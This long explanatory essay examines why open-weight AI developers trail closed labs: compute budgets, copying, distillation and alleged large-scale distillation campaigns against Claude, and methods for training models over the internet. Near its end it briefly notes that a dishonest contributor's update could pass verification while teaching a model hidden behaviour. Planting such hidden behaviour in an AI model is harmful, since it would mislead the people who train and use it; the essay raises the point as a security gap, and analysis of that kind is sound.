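Copying lets a follower skip the experiments that failed. Just knowing that something is possible also helps, because a company will put more people on a problem once a rival has solved it. Reasoning models spread this way within months of the release of OpenAI's o1.

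Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. If both numbers are right, DeepSeek came close to o1's performance with a tenth of the training compute. This is the best single example of efficiency making up a tenfold shortfall. But developers had just found an unusually large improvement at the time and were all still learning to use it, and the o1 figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

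Rich labs copy too, and may do it faster. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Researchers also move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, and from universities to the big labs.

Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from one another's research. Ho cites one result in which a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. He admits that market value isn't comparable to compute efficiency, so the result gives only a loose sense of scale, but it suggests that companies gain much less from a rival's research than from their own.

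MiniMax's budget is better evidence. If it could copy everything it needed, it could spend nearly all its research compute on final runs, like the poor lab that already knew what to do. Instead it splits its compute between experiments and final runs in roughly the same way as OpenAI. MiniMax may be running experiments for other reasons, such as products that no leading lab makes, but it clearly hasn't been able to stop experimenting. A follower that copies also still has to finish its own training run, and Ho estimates that the leader gains about three months in that time.

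### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is the most promising of the three for a developer that is behind. In the strict sense, it means training a smaller "student" model on all the probabilities that a "teacher" model calculates for the next token. After "The capital of France is", for example, a teacher might give "Paris" 95% and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. A closed lab's customers usually see only the finished text, so a rival has to train on that instead. Most people now call both practices distillation.

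The student can learn a lot from fairly little text. DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on them. The table gives the results that Epoch AI collected. AIME is a mathematics contest for American high-school students, MATH is a larger set of contest problems, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. The sizes count only the weights that a model uses for each token.

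| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but does badly elsewhere. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four choices. Ho also found that the distilled models needed at least hundreds of times less pre-training compute on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. He distrusts the larger saving because it applies to such a narrow skill.

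Broader sets of tests suggest a smaller saving. Olmo 3, AI2's fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation saved at most a factor of six. Ho's other example is GPT-5 mini, which, judging by its speed, probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5. People comparing the two preferred the full model only about 56% of the time, though OpenAI's mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

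These examples measure savings in different things (compute, tokens and weights), so they can't be combined into one reliable number. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute shortfall several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Students may also do better on the tests their developers were targeting than on other tasks, and developers still have to pay for reinforcement learning, which distillation doesn't replace.

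### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Closed labs generally forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China at all. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made similar allegations in a memo to Congress earlier that month, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*

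In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger totals in September. The table lists the February and September allegations. They cover different periods, so the totals don't show which company used Claude most intensively.

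| Company accused | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given |

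The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distilling Claude as well.

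After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

The most disputed accusation came from the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, who said on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI companies had made their progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026)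 pointed to a lack of evidence.

The timing makes the claim harder to believe. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) counts 15 days from Fable's public release to K3's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), counts 37. In either case, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training but could not have built a model with 2.8 trillion weights around them.

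According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests Claude's text was in the training data, but it can't show which Claude model wrote the text, how much there was, or whether Moonshot collected it on purpose. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected targeted its Opus models, which are weaker than Fable. So Moonshot probably did train on Claude's outputs, but the claim about Fable remains unproven.

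The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much the student improved. Ho uses a figure of 10 million exchanges for MiniMax and, following Lambert, assumes 10,000 tokens each, for a total of 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for the Qwen students. Lambert thinks this much could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. But nobody outside these companies knows how much of the text they used or how good their models would have been without it.

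Anthropic has an interest in how people read the evidence. It competes with these companies and has long supported American export controls on advanced chips sold to China. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because large-scale extraction also "requires access to advanced chips".

Export controls can do less to limit distillation than to limit the training that comes before it and the reinforcement learning that comes after it, because distillation takes little compute. Training a model with 37 billion active weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, assuming six operations per weight per token. This is less than 1% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1.

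### Why distillation helps followers more than leaders

A developer can't distil an ability that no available model has, but a student model can still beat its teacher at some tasks. The developer can combine teachers with different strengths. It can also ask a teacher for many answers to each problem, train the student on only the correct ones, and then improve the student further with reinforcement learning. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and it may help explain why open models have come so close to closed ones in coding.

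Closed labs also distil, with the advantage that they can use unreleased models as teachers and see a teacher's full probabilities and private reasoning. scaling01 thinks that Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the general public. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos. If closed labs keep their strongest models private and sell only models distilled from them, rivals can distil only from the weaker models.

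### Why the lag is still only months

Open models are closer to the frontier than compute spending alone would predict. Most measurements in 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind. When a leader's spending grows fourfold a year, a company with a tenth of its budget is spending what the leader spent about 20 months earlier. Z.ai's 2025 spending, scaled to a full year, was below the $433 million that Anthropic spent on compute in 2023.

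The same numbers give a rough idea of how much efficiency open developers have gained. A budget that grows fourfold a year is 1.6 times larger after four months and 2.5 times larger after eight. A follower with a tenth of the leader's current budget therefore had to match the leader's older model with about a sixth (1.6 ÷ 10) to a quarter (2.5 ÷ 10) of what the leader was spending when it released that model.

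This is approximate, because a dollar buys more compute each year and the tenfold shortfall applies to MiniMax and Z.ai, while Moonshot, which makes the leading open model, may have more compute. But a four- to sixfold gain fits Ho's guess about distillation surprisingly well. It also means the claim about efficiency is half right, since open developers have made up most of a tenfold shortfall when measured against an older model, but not enough to match the newest one.

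Ho guesses, without much confidence, that the lag in capability has been steady because the ratio between the two sides' compute hasn't changed much. The evidence is patchy, because Epoch AI has more data on individual training runs than on whole budgets, and the compute gap between training runs has grown somewhat. Reasoning models also made everyone more efficient during the same period, which makes the effect of compute harder to isolate.

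Lambert credits talent and sufficient compute, but he also writes in Interconnects that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American labs do, because good scores help them raise money and win users. Distillation helps them get those scores, but he calls it "not a panacea" and doubts that rules against it would decide who leads.

If Ho's explanation is right, the measured lag should grow when the closed labs' share of compute grows. If Lambert's is right, the lag could stay at a few months even as closed models become much more useful in practice. The longer lags on private tests give Lambert some support, though they don't show that the hidden part of the gap is growing.

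They also disagree about distillation. Ho finds it the most compelling explanation for how poorer developers keep up, while Lambert treats it as one of several things that help. Anthropic's September totals make Ho's view more plausible than it was in April, since they suggest that most of the leading Chinese developers were collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale. If closed labs managed to block distillation for a year, that would test Ho's view, which implies that the lag should then grow noticeably.

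Open developers may also be matching closed models' scores by using larger models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice the 1.5 trillion in a new model from Cursor, a maker of programming tools. Cursor's chief executive has described Opus and GPT models as similar in size to that model. scaling01 infers that he meant Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and concludes that beating Opus 4.8 on some tests would not show that K3 has a better design. scaling01 also suggests that the closed labs had finished far larger models but were holding them back because of legal uncertainty, which would have made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. Both points rest partly on rumour, since the closed labs don't publish the sizes of their models.

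### What could widen the gap

The closed labs are building much faster than before. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that they are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in total at the end of 2025.

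Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, but efficiency makes that compute worth five times as much, so the shortfall is in effect twofold. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so the follower is six months behind. If the follower's compute only doubles over the next year, its shortfall grows to twentyfold, or fourfold after adjusting for efficiency, and the lag rises to twelve months. This simple model leaves out a great deal, but it implies that open developers must increase their spending as fast as the closed labs just to keep the lag constant.

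Export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to keep up, because they can't freely buy the best American chips and can't yet get enough good ones at home. Ho thinks the compute gap between American and Chinese labs is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. He quotes Tang Jie, then head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Closed labs also have more customers, and Lambert suggests that they could keep training a model directly on feedback from people who use it for real work. A developer of open weights misses much of this feedback when other companies host its model, because the conversations take place on those companies' servers. Chinese models do have many users. Several are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models, though Ho warns that its figures are misleading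 because most people who use Claude don't go through it.

The effect of AI systems doing AI research is the hardest to predict. A lab with more compute can run more copies of a better model to write code and carry out experiments, so its lead in capability could grow even if its lead in hardware didn't. In April, Ho thought the benefits so far were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

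Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That growth can't continue for long, because it would multiply use about 4,000 times in a year. The estimate measures how much work the researchers give to the agents, not how much faster they make discoveries.

Open developers can use AI in their research too. scaling01 puts K3 level with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Better code of this kind lets a lab run more experiments on the same hardware. The closed labs' advantage will probably come less from exclusive tools than from running many more AI models at once.

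### What could narrow it

Chinese companies could get more compute from domestic chips, smuggled chips, or capacity rented abroad. Ho thinks China is more likely to catch up in chip production the further ahead one looks, and he sees signs in its latest Five-Year Plan that the government wants to push harder for this. Catching up could matter a great deal in the 2030s, but new chip factories take years to build and won't help with the models of 2027.

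Renting servers abroad is quicker than waiting for China to make more chips. According to The Insider, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. If so, Moonshot may already be less short of compute than MiniMax and Z.ai, which would help explain why its models are ahead of theirs. But the United States could end such arrangements faster than it could stop China from making chips, because foreign data centres depend on American suppliers.

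More compute would bring a follower closer to the frontier, but its efficiency advantage would shrink as it caught up. The simple calculation above is too optimistic in giving no lag to a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute, because much of the fivefold gain comes from copying and distilling existing models. To overtake the leader, the developer would have to run more of its own experiments, including ones that fail, so it would need considerably more than a fifth of the leader's compute.

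## How a model can be trained over the internet

A developer with too little hardware could borrow from people with some to spare, but the machines would be far apart. Chips in one data centre exchange data at hundreds of gigabits per second, thousands of times faster than a typical home connection, which uploads at about 60 megabits per second. Researchers have cut the communication that training needs by a factor of several thousand, and since 2024 a few companies have trained models with billions of weights over ordinary internet connections. The best of these models is roughly as good as one that Meta released in 2023.

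### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide the work. Every machine holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight indicating how to change that weight so the model predicts the text better. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. No machine can start the next batch until the averages arrive.

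Epoch AI works out what this would mean for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on a 60-megabit connection:

1. The gradient has 671 billion numbers. At 32 bits each, that is about 21 trillion bits.
2. Each machine has to send its own numbers and receive the averages, which doubles the traffic to 43 trillion bits per update.
3. At 60 million bits per second, one update takes a little over 8 days.
4. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take some 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

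Three remedies reduce this to months. The table applies them in turn, but the calculation is idealised and is not a forecast by Epoch AI.

| Change | Traffic divided by | Time spent communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | About 5,000 years |
| Synchronise every 500 steps | 500 | 11 years |
| Send 4 bits per number instead of 32 | 8 | 1.3 years |
| Send only a quarter of the numbers | 4 | 4 months |

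The arithmetic leaves out computing time and assumes that none of the changes makes the model learn less from each batch. It also leaves out the data needed to identify which weights the numbers belong to when a machine sends only the largest quarter of them. Marking each weight with a yes or a no takes one bit per weight, which is as much data as the 4-bit numbers themselves, so the four months become eight. The machines can avoid sending this extra data by all using the same random quarter.

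Every machine in this example must also hold the whole model, which takes up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and training requires extra memory. Each machine would therefore have to be a rack of data-centre chips on a home internet connection, a combination few people have.

### Synchronising less often

The 500-fold saving comes from a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each worker train alone for hundreds of steps before it compares notes with the others. A worker can be one computer or a whole cluster. The method has two loops, one inside the other:

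1. All *M* workers start from the same weights, θ.
2. Worker *m* trains its own copy on its own text for *H* steps, without contacting anyone, and ends with the weights θₘ. These are the inner steps.
3. The worker calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and shares the result.
4. The workers average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / *M*.
5. A second optimiser uses Δ to update θ. This is the outer step.
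6. Everyone takes the new θ and returns to step 2.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and three workers move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.06. The simplest outer step subtracts that average and sets the weight to 0.94. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction moves further. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than simple averaging.

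The main DiLoCo experiment trained a model with 150 million weights on eight workers, with 500 inner steps between rounds. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same amount of text and compute. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. With 1,000 inner steps between rounds, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than with 50.

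The largest model in those experiments had 400 million weights, so the 500 inner steps in the chain above are a bold assumption for a model over a thousand times bigger. Teams that trained larger models over the internet synchronised more often. Prime Intellect used 100 inner steps for INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI used 30 for its 72-billion-weight model.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but the workers still send everything at once and wait for it to arrive. Streaming DiLoCo, a refinement, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times. With three fragments and 30 inner steps, for example, workers could send the first fragment after step 10, the second after step 20 and the third after step 30. They keep training while each fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. Epoch AI puts the combined saving from this method and 4-bit numbers at about 100-fold.

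Streaming DiLoCo still makes fast workers wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes that requirement. Once a minimum number of workers are ready, a central program collects their updates and gives more weight to those from workers that have processed more text. A worker that drops out just misses some rounds.

The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed every 13 seconds. When all the chips worked as one group, they spent only 40% of their time on useful work, even though the group could shrink to exclude broken parts. When they were divided into 16 independent groups, that share rose to 86%. The team ran its real experiments on only thousands of chips, and it designed the system for one owner's data centres. But volunteers' computers drop out far more often than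 Google's, so there is even more reason to use a method like this in a volunteer pool.

### Sending smaller updates

The other two remedies shrink each update. Quantisation uses fewer bits per number. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with about four billion for 32 bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest ones or a random selection. Both methods discard information, and a small change that is never sent would be lost for good.

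Error feedback fixes most of this. Each worker keeps a record of what it has not yet sent and adds it to the next update. If *e* is the leftover from earlier rounds and *C* is the compression, then:

- sent = *C*(β*e* + Δ)
- new *e* = β*e* + Δ − sent

The factor β shrinks old leftovers each round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 0.95. For example, if a worker computes a change of 0.03 to a weight each round, but only changes above 0.05 are large enough to send, it sends nothing in the first round. In the second, it adds 95% of the leftover 0.03 to the new 0.03 and sends the total, 0.0585.

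Lidin and colleagues compressed their updates much more than the idealised chain does. They divided most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only 64 numbers from each block. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block, so the positions used six times as much bandwidth as the values. A block therefore needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold saving. With 30 inner steps between rounds, each worker sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism, compared with the 16,000-fold reduction the chain assumes.

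### Splitting the model between machines

Model parallelism gives each machine only part of the model, so unlike DiLoCo, it can use computers that can't hold the whole model. The version that suits the internet best is pipeline parallelism, in which the first machine holds the first few layers, the second holds the next few, and so on. The first machine runs a piece of text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next machine. After the last machine has run its layers, gradients travel back along the same route and each machine updates its own layers.

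SWARM, a method that Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to poorly connected machines. It relies on what they call the square-cube law. Doubling the width of a model doubles the length of the activations that one machine sends to the next. But each layer's grids of weights get twice as many rows and columns, so the computation grows fourfold. Each machine computes for twice as long per bit it sends, so a slow connection delays it less. Larger models are therefore easier to train this way, but only up to a point, because faster chips finish the computation sooner and make the connection the bottleneck again.

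Machines training a wide model still have to send each other a lot of data. In 2026, Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on a system called Agora. A machine would normally pass on 5,120 numbers for each token, and each piece of text was 4,096 tokens long. Sending the numbers for one piece would take 671 million bits, or more than three seconds on a 200-megabit connection (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). The contributors' machines typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to do the computation.

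Pluralis' solution is to make every layer add its results along a small set of directions that all the machines know in advance. A machine can then send about 50 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next machine rebuilds the full list exactly. Similarly, a point in a room normally needs three coordinates, but two are enough if everyone knows which table it is on. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method, which Pluralis also calls Protocol Models. It reports that models on the scale of a billion weights learned as well over 80-megabit connections as over 100-gigabit ones in a data centre.

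The restriction costs some capacity. Pluralis-8B has the shape of a 12-billion-weight model, but only 8.6 billion numbers in it can vary freely.

Several machines share each stage of the pipeline, so they must also keep their copies of that stage in agreement. In Pluralis-8B, they averaged a random 5% of the weights every 20 steps, in the background. They all used the same random selection, so they didn't need to tell each other which weights they were sending.

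Pipeline parallelism also means that no contributor ever holds the complete model. Avraham and colleagues count this as an advantage because the people who trained the model could keep its value instead of losing it to someone who copies the file. Pluralis is working on ways to make the weights impossible to extract from contributors' machines. This approach has a drawback for anyone who wants pooled compute to produce open-weight models, since a pool built this way could more easily keep its model closed.

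### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at tasks don't depend on one another, so thousands of machines can run them separately, much as volunteers' computers played chess games for Leela. Each machine downloads the current weights and sends back only text. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-weight model is 64 gigabytes, while a 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes. This imbalance suits home connections, which usually download much faster than they upload.

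The download is still slow. At 500 megabits per second, 64 gigabytes take 17 minutes. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids the wait by letting machines generate answers with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while the new weights download.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest decentralised example that Epoch AI found. More than 800 machines generated answers, which the company used to train QwQ-32B further. The method compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. INTELLECT-2 discarded those questions, so it had to generate more answers for each useful one, and generating answers used four times as much compute as updating the weights. About 80% of the compute therefore went into generating answers, which is easy to distribute.

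INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model whose expensive early training Alibaba had already paid for. It is evidence that a pool can improve an existing open-weight model, but not that a pool can train one from scratch.

Prime Intellect trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so it shouldn't count as a success for pooled compute, even though the company is known for pooling. The run was larger and also used asynchronous reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks, perhaps rightly, that its success prepares the way for larger decentralised runs.

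### The runs so far

The table lists the main models that companies have trained from scratch over the internet. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
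| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with suitable hardware |

Pluralis had earlier trained another 8-billion-weight model, Protocol Model 8B, to test its compression. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Protocol Model 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Even Covenant-72B, the largest run in the table, used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

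INTELLECT-1 was trained on up to 14 machines with eight H100 chips each. Epoch AI estimates from the model's published test results that it scores about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-4 scores 126. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that Alibaba trained centrally with about the same compute at around the same time, has a similar score. This suggests that training over the internet did INTELLECT-1 little harm and that its low score is mostly due to how little compute it had.

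Lidin and colleagues gave the first three models the same tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B got 67.1%, INTELLECT-1 got 32.7% and Consilience got 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers. The Consilience weights came from the first part of an unfinished run, and Lidin and colleagues work for a competitor. Still, Consilience had used about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 by that point, so its result suggests that a large pooled run can produce a poor model.

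Two centrally trained models of similar size scored slightly below Covenant-72B on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2 70B got 65.6% and K2, from the research group LLM360, got 65.5%. Llama 2 was ahead on most of the other tests, including HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending for a passage (84.3% to 80.6%). Covenant-72B used a little over half of Llama 2's compute, but it also benefited from nearly three more years of progress in preparing training data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled.

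Workers reportedly spent 20 minutes training and 70 seconds communicating in each round, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. But 70 seconds seems too short for the reported connection speeds, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At 14 bits for one weight in 64, an update to a 72-billion-weight model would be about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it would take over two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other workers would take about ten. The figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster. If the speeds are correct, the chips were probably busy only about two-thirds of the time, unless much of the transfer happened during training.

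Pluralis-8B is the most recent run and the closest to the popular idea of pooled compute. It lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and used 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. Relative to its chips' rated speed, the pool processed text 63% as efficiently as a cluster of H100s. Its training loss, a measure of prediction error, ended at 2.41 and stayed close to that of a central run for as long as the two overlapped. But the central run used the same compression and stopped less than halfway through, so the comparison can't show how much the compression raised the loss.

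The pool was also small. Its chips had a combined rated speed of about 40,000 trillion FLOP per second, roughly that of 40 H100s. At 63% efficiency, they did the work of about 25 H100s in a data centre.

Pluralis supplied much of the pool's computing power itself. Only its own machines ran the first and last stages of the pipeline, which accounted for 30% of the total. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were as fast as the ones at the ends, Pluralis provided more than half of the computing power. A machine needed at least 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory to join, and the median one had 504, far more than a gaming computer has, so the contributors weren't typical home users.

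### Quality falls as machines join

A model trained across many small workers learns less from the same compute than one trained on a single cluster. Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, or by about 1.145 for each of the three doublings. At that rate, going to ten thousand workers, about 13.3 doublings, has the same effect as dividing the compute by about 6. Epoch AI calls this sixfold penalty a naive extrapolation.

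The estimate draws on experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), which compared DiLoCo, synchronising every 30 steps, with ordinary data parallelism for models of different sizes. With eight workers, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9% higher than data parallelism's for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two workers, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism on the larger model.

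Comparing neighbouring model sizes in the results gives a rough conversion of these percentages into compute. Training with eight workers needs about 1.8 times the compute at 90 million weights and about 1.25 times at 2.4 billion. If the lower figure is right for large models, the same extrapolation to 10,000 workers gives a penalty of a factor of 2.7 instead of 6.

But other evidence suggests that adding workers can stop helping long before 10,000. When Douillard and colleagues went from 8 workers to 64, each doing the same number of steps, they used eight times as much compute and text, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Giving a single worker eight times as many steps lowered it from 16.23 to 14.72. Their model was small, though, and may have had little left to learn.

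Pluralis had a related problem. The last stage of its pipeline was the slowest, and more machines there would have sped up the whole run. It decided against adding them because the copies of that stage would have drifted further apart, and Avraham and colleagues judged that this would hurt the model more than the extra speed would help it.

Organisers can avoid much of the penalty by using a few large workers. Covenant AI combined at most 20 per round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. This probably helped the model, but it ruled out almost everyone with a computer at home.

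### Contributors who leave, and contributors who cheat

Ordinary training software stops when any machine fails. Even Meta, which owned all 16,384 chips it used to train Llama 3.1 405B, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A pool has to keep training through far more interruptions. Pluralis-8B never had many more than 60 contributors at once, but it had 669 arrivals and 607 departures. When a large group left together, the training loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that learning suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging.

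Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 workers per round, and at least 70 took part at some stage. When the number of workers fell midway through the run, the model would need more steps to get through its text, so the organisers had to postpone the planned decline in the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Unreliable contributors can therefore delay a run even if they don't damage the model.

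Dishonest contributors are a harder problem, because one bad update reaches everyone. Covenant AI pays contributors through a blockchain, which gives them a reason to fake work. It checks their updates with a system called Gauntlet, which applies each update it tests to the model and measures whether predictions improve on a small sample of text. Each contributor is assigned text to train on. An update that improves predictions more on other text than on the assigned text suggests copying, so its sender gets a negative score. Covenant AI also scales down unusually large updates so that no contributor can dominate the average. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates each round and the system used 16.9 of them, though it left some out because it already had enough.

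Pluralis instead checks participants before they join. A central server tests each machine's speed and connection, verifies that it is running unmodified software and gives it a signed pass that other machines can check. The pass expires quickly, so Pluralis can remove a participant by not renewing it.

These defences make open participation workable, but in both, one organisation's software determines whose work counts. They may also miss subtle attacks. Gauntlet's main test measures only whether an update improves the model's predictions on a sample of text, and an update that does so could still teach the model some hidden behaviour.

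### What remains untested

Epoch AI concludes that slow connections probably won't stop pooled training from reaching frontier scale, though its worked example falls short of that. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it calculates that sending 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them, would allow a model eight times as large. A model that size also needs about eight times as much text, so the run would take 64 times the compute. Streaming DiLoCo could double the model's size again, which would quadruple the compute. The total would be 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Closing that gap would require heavier compression or faster connections.

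Covenant-72B has since shown that much heavier compression can work, at least with 20 workers. Nobody has published a run that combines such compression with hundreds of inner steps on a model of that size, or with thousands of workers. Pluralis' way of splitting models should become more efficient as the models grow, but the model in its largest public run had 8.6 billion weights.

The models in the table also differ in design from the best open-weight ones. They use nearly all their weights for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. DeepSeek's design saves a great deal of computation, but workers that hold complete copies of the model still have to synchronise all 671 billion weights. They therefore send about 18 times as much data as they would for a model that used all its weights and needed the same amount of computation. Researchers have proposed avoiding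 this by placing different groups of weights on different machines, but they have not tried it over the internet at anything like DeepSeek's scale.

No pool of computers has trained a large model through every stage. INTELLECT-2 started from a model that Alibaba had finished training, and Covenant AI did the final training of its chat model separately from the pooled run. A frontier model now needs both a long first stage of training and a great deal of reinforcement learning. A pool could probably manage the reinforcement learning more easily, so improving a company's open-weight model is a more realistic goal for the next few years than building a rival from scratch.

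## Whether pooled compute could exceed that of the labs

Pooled training runs have grown much faster than the closed labs' runs, and advocates of pooling expect them to catch up. Jake Brukhman runs CoinFund, a firm that invests in decentralised AI. In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), he writes that "the question is no longer whether the gap will close, but when". He takes his growth rates from Epoch AI, which concluded from the same figures in December 2025 that pooled runs were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

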